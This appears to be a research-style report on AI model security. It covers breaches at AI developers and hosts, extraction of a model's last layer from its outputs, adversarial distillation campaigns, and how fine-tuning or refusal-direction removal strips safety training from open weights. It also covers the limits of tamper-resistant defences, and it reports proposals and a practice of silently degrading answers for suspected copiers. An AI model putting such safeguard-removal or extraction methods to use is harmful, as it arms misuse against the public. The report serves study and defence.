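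Outsiders have tested part of what the anonymous former colleagues describe. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to help them take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the main repository. This took less than 72 hours and cost less than $3,000 in AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). The former colleagues may still have grievances, and some of what they describe may be years old. Their complaints and the company's reply can both be true, because the staff were mostly talking about know-how, while the company's firmest assurance is about weights.

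### Suppliers

Developers and their customers also depend on other firms, whose security they do not control. Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered the first of its two breaches on 6 October 2026. The attackers had used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Fireworks later attributed the breach to a well-known criminal group looking for money.

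On 23 October attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, Greig reports, they used that access to reach the company's development machines and run their own program there. Bloomberg's sources, relayed by UNN, said the attackers had gained access to tens of thousands of files. Fireworks initially said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It then reported an "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

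It is unclear whether any complete weights left the company. Инк, a Russian business magazine, lists model weights among the compromised data in its summary of Fireworks' statement of 9 November, but other reports mention only incomplete models or "AI-related data". Any weights that did get out were probably not those of a leading closed model. Fireworks gives developers access to open-weight models, so its customers' private versions are probably adapted from files anyone can download. A thief would gain the customer's fine-tuning and perhaps some private data.

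The damage spread to other companies. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that someone stole their personal data. An intruder obtained a key that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, had given to Fireworks, and then used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Notion, which makes workplace software, disconnected its systems from Fireworks. Fireworks sees the breaches as part of a wider wave of attacks by criminals who hijack other people's paid access to models, so the models themselves may not have been the main target.

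Two years earlier, researchers at the security firm Wiz had shown that such hosts were vulnerable. They spent about a year testing Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that store or run models for many customers. At all three they got past the barriers between customers, and they said they had reached millions of confidential models, datasets and pieces of code, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them. Of all the episodes here, this one came closest to large-scale theft of private weights.

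Software suppliers can also expose a leading developer. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that it had broken into Anthropic through flaws in third-party business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had tried for several days and failed before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. The agents reached salaries, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic said that they had not reached source code or weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done. Both companies have an interest in how the breach is seen, since an alarming report helps Cathedral sell its AI-based security and Anthropic has reason to play the matter down.

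The recent intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic show that ordinary business systems are easy to enter, but not how well the model weights would withstand a serious attempt. Infobae concludes that an AI developer is now effectively two companies, one that closely guards its models and another that runs payroll and sales on ordinary commercial software. On this view, the intruders all got into the business systems but were kept out of the models. The distinction is useful, but the evidence that the models are well guarded is weaker than this suggests. Cathedral says that it kept its access to a minimum, and a recorder in a meeting room could not test the controls around a server.

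### Why an empty record proves little

Public accusations against China have not added a known case of stolen model files. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that the White House accused mostly China-based actors in April 2026 of "industrial-scale" copying of American models, but the accusation was about distillation.

A victim may not know about a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The only traces are in access logs and network traffic, which a skilled intruder may be able to avoid or erase. Ding's uploads passed through Google's own network to its own cloud service, and Google still took a year and a half to act on them. A company's statement that it has "no indications" of theft is only as reliable as its monitoring. Fireworks' first statement about its customers' models did not hold up as the investigation continued.

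A company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's 2023 break-in did not become public until July 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are now preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of stolen weights would hurt those sales. Uber had to notify drivers and state officials because the stolen data included driving licences, but the laws requiring those notices protect personal information and do not cover a model's weights. An intelligence agency that detected a theft might also keep quiet to avoid revealing how it knew.

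Most of the cases above became public because someone wanted them to. The people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model posted them for others to use, the Mythos group went to a journalist, and Hacktron and Cathedral reported their own break-ins. A state that had stolen a leading model would probably keep the theft secret.

The lack of any report is much stronger evidence against an open leak than against a secret theft. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a leading model has leaked onto the open internet. If such a leak had a 99% chance of becoming known by now, the lack of any report should cut that estimate to about 0.2%. Suppose the same person also gives a 20% chance to a secret theft by a state, but thinks such a theft had only a one-in-four chance of becoming public. The lack of any report should then cut that estimate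 only to about 16%.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that no leading closed model is circulating openly as a stolen file. The public record is little help in judging whether a government already has a stolen copy, which depends much more on how good the developers' security was at the time.

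## How much of a closed model can be rebuilt from its answers?

A closed model computes every answer from its weights, so its answers contain some information about those weights. *Extraction* is an attempt to recover the exact values of the weights. *Imitation* is training another model to behave like the first, without recovering its weights. Researchers have extracted one layer of a commercial model, but nobody has published a way to get the rest. Imitation is far more practical. In 2026, American companies and government agencies accused several Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale.

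### What the outputs reveal about the last layer

At each step, a language model gives a score to every *token*, or word fragment, in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Just before that, the model holds its summary of the text so far in a much shorter list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's *width*, and models with more weights tend to be wider. The last layer is a table of weights that turns the short list into the long one:

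scores = last layer × short list

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out how much a model's token scores reveal about it. Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its last layer uses the first number as the first token's score and the second number as the second token's score, and adds them to get the third. One text might produce the scores (3, 1, 4) and another (2, 5, 7), but the third score is always the sum of the first two. An observer who notices this knows that only two numbers vary freely, so the width is two.

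In a real model, too, once an observer has collected more lists of scores than the model's width, each new list is a mixture of earlier ones. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048, the model's width. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave a width of 757 instead of the official 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The method also recovers the last layer's weights from the lists, but scrambled, because they are multiplied by an unknown square table of numbers. Nobody can fully unscramble them from the answers alone, since a model with a scrambled last layer and a matching adjustment before it would give identical answers.

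OpenAI allowed the team to test the method on its commercial models and confirmed the results. Recovering the whole last layer cost about $4 for a small model called ada and $12 for another called babbage. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The team estimated that recovering the full layer of each would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. At OpenAI's request, the team kept the widths secret.

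Carlini and colleagues knew of no provider that handed out complete lists of scores, so they rebuilt the lists by combining two features for software developers. One reported the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. After the team's warning, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, the researchers suggest forbidding the use of both features in the same request, which would raise the cost of the attack about tenfold. Providers could also add noise to the scores or remove the second feature, but honest developers use that feature too, for example to keep answers in a required format.

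The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it has 131 million weights (a width of 4,096 times a vocabulary of 32,000), or about 2% of the total. In the 65-billion version, the share is about 0.4%.

The other layers are much harder to recover. *Nonlinear* steps between them distort or suppress signals, so the contributions of earlier layers do not show up in the scores as simple sums. Researchers had previously rebuilt whole networks from their outputs, but those networks were tiny and used a simple kind of nonlinear step. Some of the methods also relied on changing the input by very small amounts, which is impractical with a language model because it accepts only whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover layers beyond the last one, which cannot answer questions without the rest of the model, so this kind of extraction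 does not produce an unsafe copy.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the student's developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, keeps the answers, and trains the student to predict each answer token by token. The training algorithm tries to make this number as small as possible:

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + log *p*₃ + …)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A token that the student gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave 90% adds 0.1. Pre-training uses the same calculation on ordinary text, so any competent developer already has the software.

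A company that distils its own model can give the student more to learn from than an outsider can. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, authorised distillation can use the teacher's probabilities or internal signals. For example, a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" might give "Canberra" 95%, "Sydney" 4% and "banana" almost nothing, and the student can learn from all three probabilities, while an outsider usually sees only "Canberra".

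Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies usually show customers at most a summary of this *chain of thought*, partly because the full version is such good training material. Suppose a student is learning to multiply 17 by 23. The answer alone, 391, is hard to guess. A trace breaks the problem into three easy steps that also work for other numbers: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51, and 340 + 51 = 391. On harder problems, the trace also shows where the teacher checks a result or gives up on an approach.

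For this reason, copiers try to get a model to reveal its reasoning. They may ask it to explain how it solved a problem, improve someone else's reasoning, or describe how it marks an answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people also make such requests for innocent reasons. Copiers can also have the model grade answers. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing this with Claude, which would let DeepSeek use the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning.

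### From copying style to copying skill

Early models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style better than its abilities. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and ability, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were well represented in their training examples. The paper concluded that developers would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation.

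Training on reasoning traces later gave much better results, at least in mathematics. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on only 1,000 problems, with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The model went from solving 8 of 30 problems in a mathematics competition to solving 15. The same year, DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones using about 800,000 examples. A distilled model with 32 billion weights solved 73% of the problems in that competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

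These results may be consistent with the 2023 finding. A thousand problems are far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch. The student had probably learned the mathematics in pre-training, and the traces taught it to apply that knowledge by working for longer and checking its steps. The students of 2023 were weaker, so they had less existing ability for imitation to bring out. If that is right, distillation mainly helps developers who already have a good model and would do little for a criminal group starting from nothing.

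Copiers can also reuse the answers they collect. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

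### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the developers used resellers who spread the requests over many accounts. Anthropic identified the developers from network addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, one of the three. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign by MiniMax, another of the three, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. None of the developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

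The same month, OpenAI wrote to members of the House committee on China about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). In April, the White House sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, written by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He named no companies but described campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts.

In a joint advisory of 8 September, AA26-251A, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, named six Chinese firms and accused them of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The table combines the advisory's allegations, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, with Anthropic's counts from February, which total a little over 16.5 million.

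| Company | What the advisory alleges | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Collection of reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning | Over 13 million |
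| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models | Not among the three accused |
| StepFun | Copying of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 | Not among the three accused |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Not among the three accused |

The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered them.

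On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and then found related activity among more than 15,000 users, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The 16,000 requests are far fewer than Anthropic's 16 million, but full reasoning traces are more valuable than ordinary answers. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts worked. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that independent researchers had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. The companies then closed the gaps the researchers had used.

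In a report that September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If this is true, Moonshot was stealing access to Claude, and some people who thought they were using Kimi were getting Claude's answers. One of the relayed requests, which Anthropic linked to China's army, was for analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

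The most recent claims have the least public evidence. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. Its sources were anonymous, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim.

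### What the accused say, and what outsiders can check

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the allegations as groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

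The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. American academics used it in the *s1* experiment, for example. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Breaking those terms is not a crime in itself. In private talks in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. NDTV reports that Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

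Outsiders can check very little of this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. Even complete account records would only show who collected the answers, not what they did with them. Comparing the models doesn't settle the question either, because a model can pick up ChatGPT's phrasing from the many ChatGPT answers people have posted online.

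Published Chinese research papers describe training on American models' answers, so developers clearly do this. It is uncertain how much each company took and how much of that collection was organised and covert.

### How much of the progress is copied?

If copying explained most of China's progress in AI, better defences against it would slow Chinese developers and everyone who downloads their open-weight models. The advisory comes close to claiming that copying does explain most of it, calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. It also says that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. This point is weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek itself had said that the figure covered only the final training run.

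An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and algorithms. Neither view is an independent measurement, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion tokens of American answers would be less than 0.1% of that. Distillation cannot have replaced this first and most expensive stage. It could matter a great deal afterwards, when a developer teaches the finished base model to reason, write code and use tools. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1, far fewer than MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges but more than DeepSeek's own alleged 150,000. The number of exchanges is a poor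 guide to their value, though, because the *s1* team got a large improvement from 1,000 well-chosen problems.

The accusers themselves concede some limits. NSTM-4, as quoted by Asia Times, states that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Anthropic says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Shanghai Jiao Tong's researchers warned in their own paper that a developer who relies on distillation has to wait for someone else's breakthroughs.

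The core question in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is how much Chinese models benefit from training on American models' answers. Answering it properly would require someone to train the same model with and without those answers and publish both results. The accused companies could do this, but they have little reason to.

### Does safety training carry over?

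A student model learns whatever its examples contain, which can include refusals. In the 2023 study, Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation models produced less toxic output when trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because the models also learned to decline some requests. But a company that wants to copy coding ability will mostly ask coding questions, which the teacher model rarely refuses. The company can also delete any refusals before training.

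A model trained on another model's answers can acquire dangerous skills from harmless examples. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI warns that a model trained on many ordinary answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also help with attacks. The original model's refusals don't prevent this, because the copier never has to ask for anything that model would refuse.

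Some of the companies' claims go further than the published evidence. In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum writes that distilled models have learned "little, if any" of the original model's safety training. Neither publication includes a test of this. Testing it would involve training one base model with the original model's answers and another without them, then comparing what each refuses.

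In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US assessment centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete attacks on software flaws. That rating is a good reason to worry about GLM-5.3, but it doesn't establish how much of the model's ability came from distillation, or whether distillation made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

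A copier can also use the teacher model to train behaviors of its own choosing into the copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those topics. A developer willing to do this for political topics could also train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons.

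### Making answers harder to copy

Any answer that is useful to a customer is also useful for training a student model. Providers therefore concentrate on hiding the full reasoning, which most customers can do without, and spotting unusual patterns of use. A request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning looks normal on its own but suspicious when hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic looks for such patterns and shares what it finds with other AI companies. It has also tightened checks on the types of account that fraudsters used most, including those for education and security research.

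In October, Anthropic said that new defences had left distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from Claude, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That figure doesn't cover ordinary answers, which distillers may still be able to collect in large numbers. OpenAI reports an even larger improvement in tests with simulated attackers, who recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

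Both companies measured their own defences. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its protection will last, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Effective defences at one company may also push copiers towards another. IBTimes UK reports that the sources behind October's claims about GPT-6 Astra said Chinese labs had turned to OpenAI because Anthropic's defences had become stricter. As long as several companies sell access to comparable models, the least protected company limits how well the others' defences can prevent copying.

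Measures against copying also affect honest customers. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer gets no answer. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for copiers, but customers whose requests are blocked by mistake may have to pay too. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that used Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million. If, for example, one request in 1,000 came from a copier and the filter caught them all, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that about half of the blocked requests were legitimate.

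The September advisory suggests that providers also give suspected copiers subtly altered answers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. In principle, a few wrong steps scattered through thousands of answers could spoil a training set, and a copier who doesn't know which answers are wrong can't easily remove them. The Next Web objects that providers would be acting on suspicion, and that a customer they suspected by mistake would get worse answers with no way of knowing. If that customer relies on the answers to write software, a hidden error could do more damage than a refusal, which the customer would at least notice.

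Anthropic has already used hidden measures for a related purpose. In June 2026, it announced that it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing models, without telling them when this happened. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its measures against distillation remained visible to users. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, believed this was the first silent intervention Anthropic had announced.

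Covert changes may also be easier for copiers to detect than for honest customers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, the people running the campaigns checked whether providers had altered their models to frustrate them. A company that collects millions of answers can compare them across accounts and models, which a small business asking one question can't do.

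## Why is safety training easy to remove from open weights?

Hidden reasoning and account checks can protect a model only while it stays on its provider's machines. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain them, and a little retraining is usually enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. It takes so little because safety training leaves a model's knowledge almost untouched and mainly changes whether the model uses it.

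### A thin layer of behaviour

During safety training, a model can earn its reward by withholding an answer it could give, and it gets no reward for forgetting that answer. Training also starts from the pre-trained weights, and nothing in the process pushes them to change more than necessary. A model that has learned to decline questions about nerve agents therefore keeps its knowledge of the chemistry, much of which it also needs to answer questions about pesticides.

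Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 how little fine-tuning it can take to weaken safety training. They used OpenAI's customisation service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents, and the model began to comply with harmful requests well beyond those examples. Ten examples can't teach a model chemistry or computer security, so it must have had those abilities already. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less severely.

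Later teams got similar results with open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model with under $200 of computing power, and another needed only about a hundred examples. Closed models with a fine-tuning service have the same weakness, but their providers can screen customers' training data and delete altered models.

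Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a minimal change, which they called a "wrapper", on top of a model's abilities. On their account, the wrapper makes it look as if the abilities themselves have changed, but a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task brings them back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage at the start.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified part of this layer of safety training in the list of numbers a model uses to summarize the text. A toy model might have only two numbers in its list, one for the topic and one for how alarming the request is. It refuses whenever the second number is high. If someone holds that number at zero, the model never refuses, but the first number still contains all the information about the topic.

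Real models have thousands of numbers in the list, and no single one represents alarm. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights, and in each one they found a particular mixture of the numbers, called a *direction*, that served the same purpose. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and refused even harmless ones when they added it.

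This result explains how someone can remove a model's refusals without further training and with little damage to the rest of the model. If refusal were inseparable from a model's knowledge of chemistry, removing one would damage the other. The experiment covered models available in 2024, so it doesn't prove that refusal is as easy to isolate in every later model, but removal has continued to work on newer ones.

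### How the gap grows with size

A refusal rate shows how willing a model is to help, not how much help it could give. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two in a single score:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on a test of related knowledge

The *safety gap* is how much a model's score changes when someone removes its safeguards. Open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks measured the models' willingness to answer. A multiple-choice test on related but harmless subjects, which models rarely refuse to take, measured their knowledge.

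In tests of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, most models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions with safeguards intact. They answered up to 95% once the safeguards were removed. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology test, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

At 95% compliance, those accuracies would give the smallest model a score of 0.52 and the largest 0.81. The true difference is probably larger, because guessing every answer would get 25% of a four-choice test right. The smallest model had covered about 40% of the distance from 25% to 100% accuracy, and the largest about 80%.

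With safeguards intact, most of the models scored below 0.05, and scores did not clearly rise with model size. The larger models contained more knowledge but still refused, so a developer who tested only the intact versions would see similarly low scores for weak and strong models. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 72 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

The score is a rough proxy. Nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous questions would work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score could exaggerate the danger if a model that does well on harmless biology questions does worse on dangerous ones. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

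*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a larger Waterloo-led study, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 variations of each kind on every model. An automated grader scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while lowering the model's result on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth.

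That figure is the best result from hundreds of attempts per model, so it does not describe what a typical hobbyist would achieve on the first try. But a determined attacker can also make hundreds of attempts, and needs only one to succeed. Most of the study's models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but the researchers also ran some tests on models with 32 and 70 billion.

Researchers have published much less evidence on the largest open-weight models, some of which have over a trillion weights. Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate software to fine-tune the 405-billion-weight Llama on their eight-chip machine, and could not try the Arditi method on it. Larger models are more expensive to tamper with, but neither study found that they have stronger safeguards.

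### What modification costs in ability

Some methods of removing refusals reduce a model's abilities more than others. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their altered Llama models harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the refusal direction had almost no effect on quality.

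The damage from fine-tuning did not show up on the multiple-choice test. A model can still pick the right option out of four after it has become worse at writing a useful answer. Someone who wants help with a long technical task needs good written answers, so claims that an altered model has lost no ability deserve some suspicion if they rest only on multiple-choice tests.

Damage can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some altered models got high harmfulness scores even though they may no longer have been capable enough to give practical help. An automated grader may give a high score to an answer that is convincing but wrong.

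Some altered models do lose ability, but this is a weak safeguard because the largest models have the most dangerous knowledge and, in the Llama tests, lost the least ability from fine-tuning.

### Replacing a developer's values in public

In November 2026, Nous Research, an AI developer in Texas, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to change its political answers. Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" since 2023, and the original model avoids or deflects questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Nous fine-tuned it on about 52.8 million tokens and published the result as Arete-27B. By Nous's own count, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, and the model remained as good at carrying out tasks, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*.

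Pre-training uses far more than 52.8 million tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 280,000 times as many. Nous concluded that the political layer was thin and that developers had applied it late in training. It also claimed that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away".

One company's test of its own product can't support a claim about every open model. *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Nous used 803 questions on seven subjects, including free speech, democracy and data protection, and did not remove all of the model's conditioning. The average score for factual accuracy rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. Training the model not to evade questions evidently did not make its answers accurate, perhaps because it had never learned some of the facts.

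Like Nous, the Israeli security start-up Hirundo says it can remove Qwen's political bias, and it plans to publish a "Westernized" version, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

Many people would consider these changes an improvement. But developers add both political evasions and refusals to help with weapons after a model has learned most of what it knows. Alibaba can't make people keep the evasions in a published model, and safety-minded developers have the same problem with refusals.

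### Training a model to resist change

Some researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the goal as making removal take an amount of work closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. A *step* is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

In one approach, the developer simulates harmful modifications during safety training and adjusts the model so that it keeps refusing afterwards. Another scrambles the model's internal signals when a dangerous topic comes up, so that it can't produce a coherent answer. *Unlearning* aims to delete the dangerous knowledge itself.

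The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that in other researchers' tests, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study, also by Qi and others, in which small changes to the attacker's training settings defeated supposedly resistant models. The inventors had tested their defences against some attacks, but a real attacker can use others.

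Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama with such defences built in. All five still had a worst-case score above 0.74. Poor copying of the methods can't explain these results, because the researchers used the weights that the defences' inventors had released. Some defences may make an attacker search longer for a method that works, but none of the five stopped an attacker who kept searching.

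Unlearning is also easy to reverse. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites work in which as few as ten were enough, and those examples had nothing to do with the dangerous subject. They couldn't have taught the model the subject again, so the unlearning methods must have hidden the knowledge in the weights rather than deleted it.

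A more unusual idea is to teach the model falsehoods about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who gets past its refusals receives wrong instructions. Casper and colleagues say that the falsehoods don't yet carry over reliably to new questions and can interfere with the model's answers on related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tried training on made-up documents on a large scale and reported that it did not work well.

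According to Casper and colleagues, the defences that withstood several rounds of fine-tuning usually damaged the model's fluency and general knowledge. A developer who publishes weights in the hope that people will build on them has little reason to accept that damage, especially if a rival's model doesn't have it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to avoid teaching a model dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

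Their filter first searched each document for a list of technical terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these and were kept without further review. In one version, a small AI model then read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and included a good deal of ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the models.

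The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

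A few dozen examples may be enough to undo a refusal, because the attacker only has to get the model to use knowledge it already has. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find text that contains it. In ordinary English, 300 million tokens is roughly as much text as 2,000 long books.

But an attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant information in the request, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Many models can now search the web and read what they find, so they may be able to look up the facts they are missing.

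Scrambling the model's internal signals gave some protection against this, so the researchers combined it with filtering. However, none of the defences they tried stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information, both of which an attacker can do with a published model.

Web access may still not make up for knowledge a model lacks. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers in their field, and Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of models. A model that has never learned virology might choose poor search terms or fail to notice that a source is wrong. The researchers knew of no test of this in large models on realistic tasks, so it is still unclear how much protection filtering training data gives when a model has web access.

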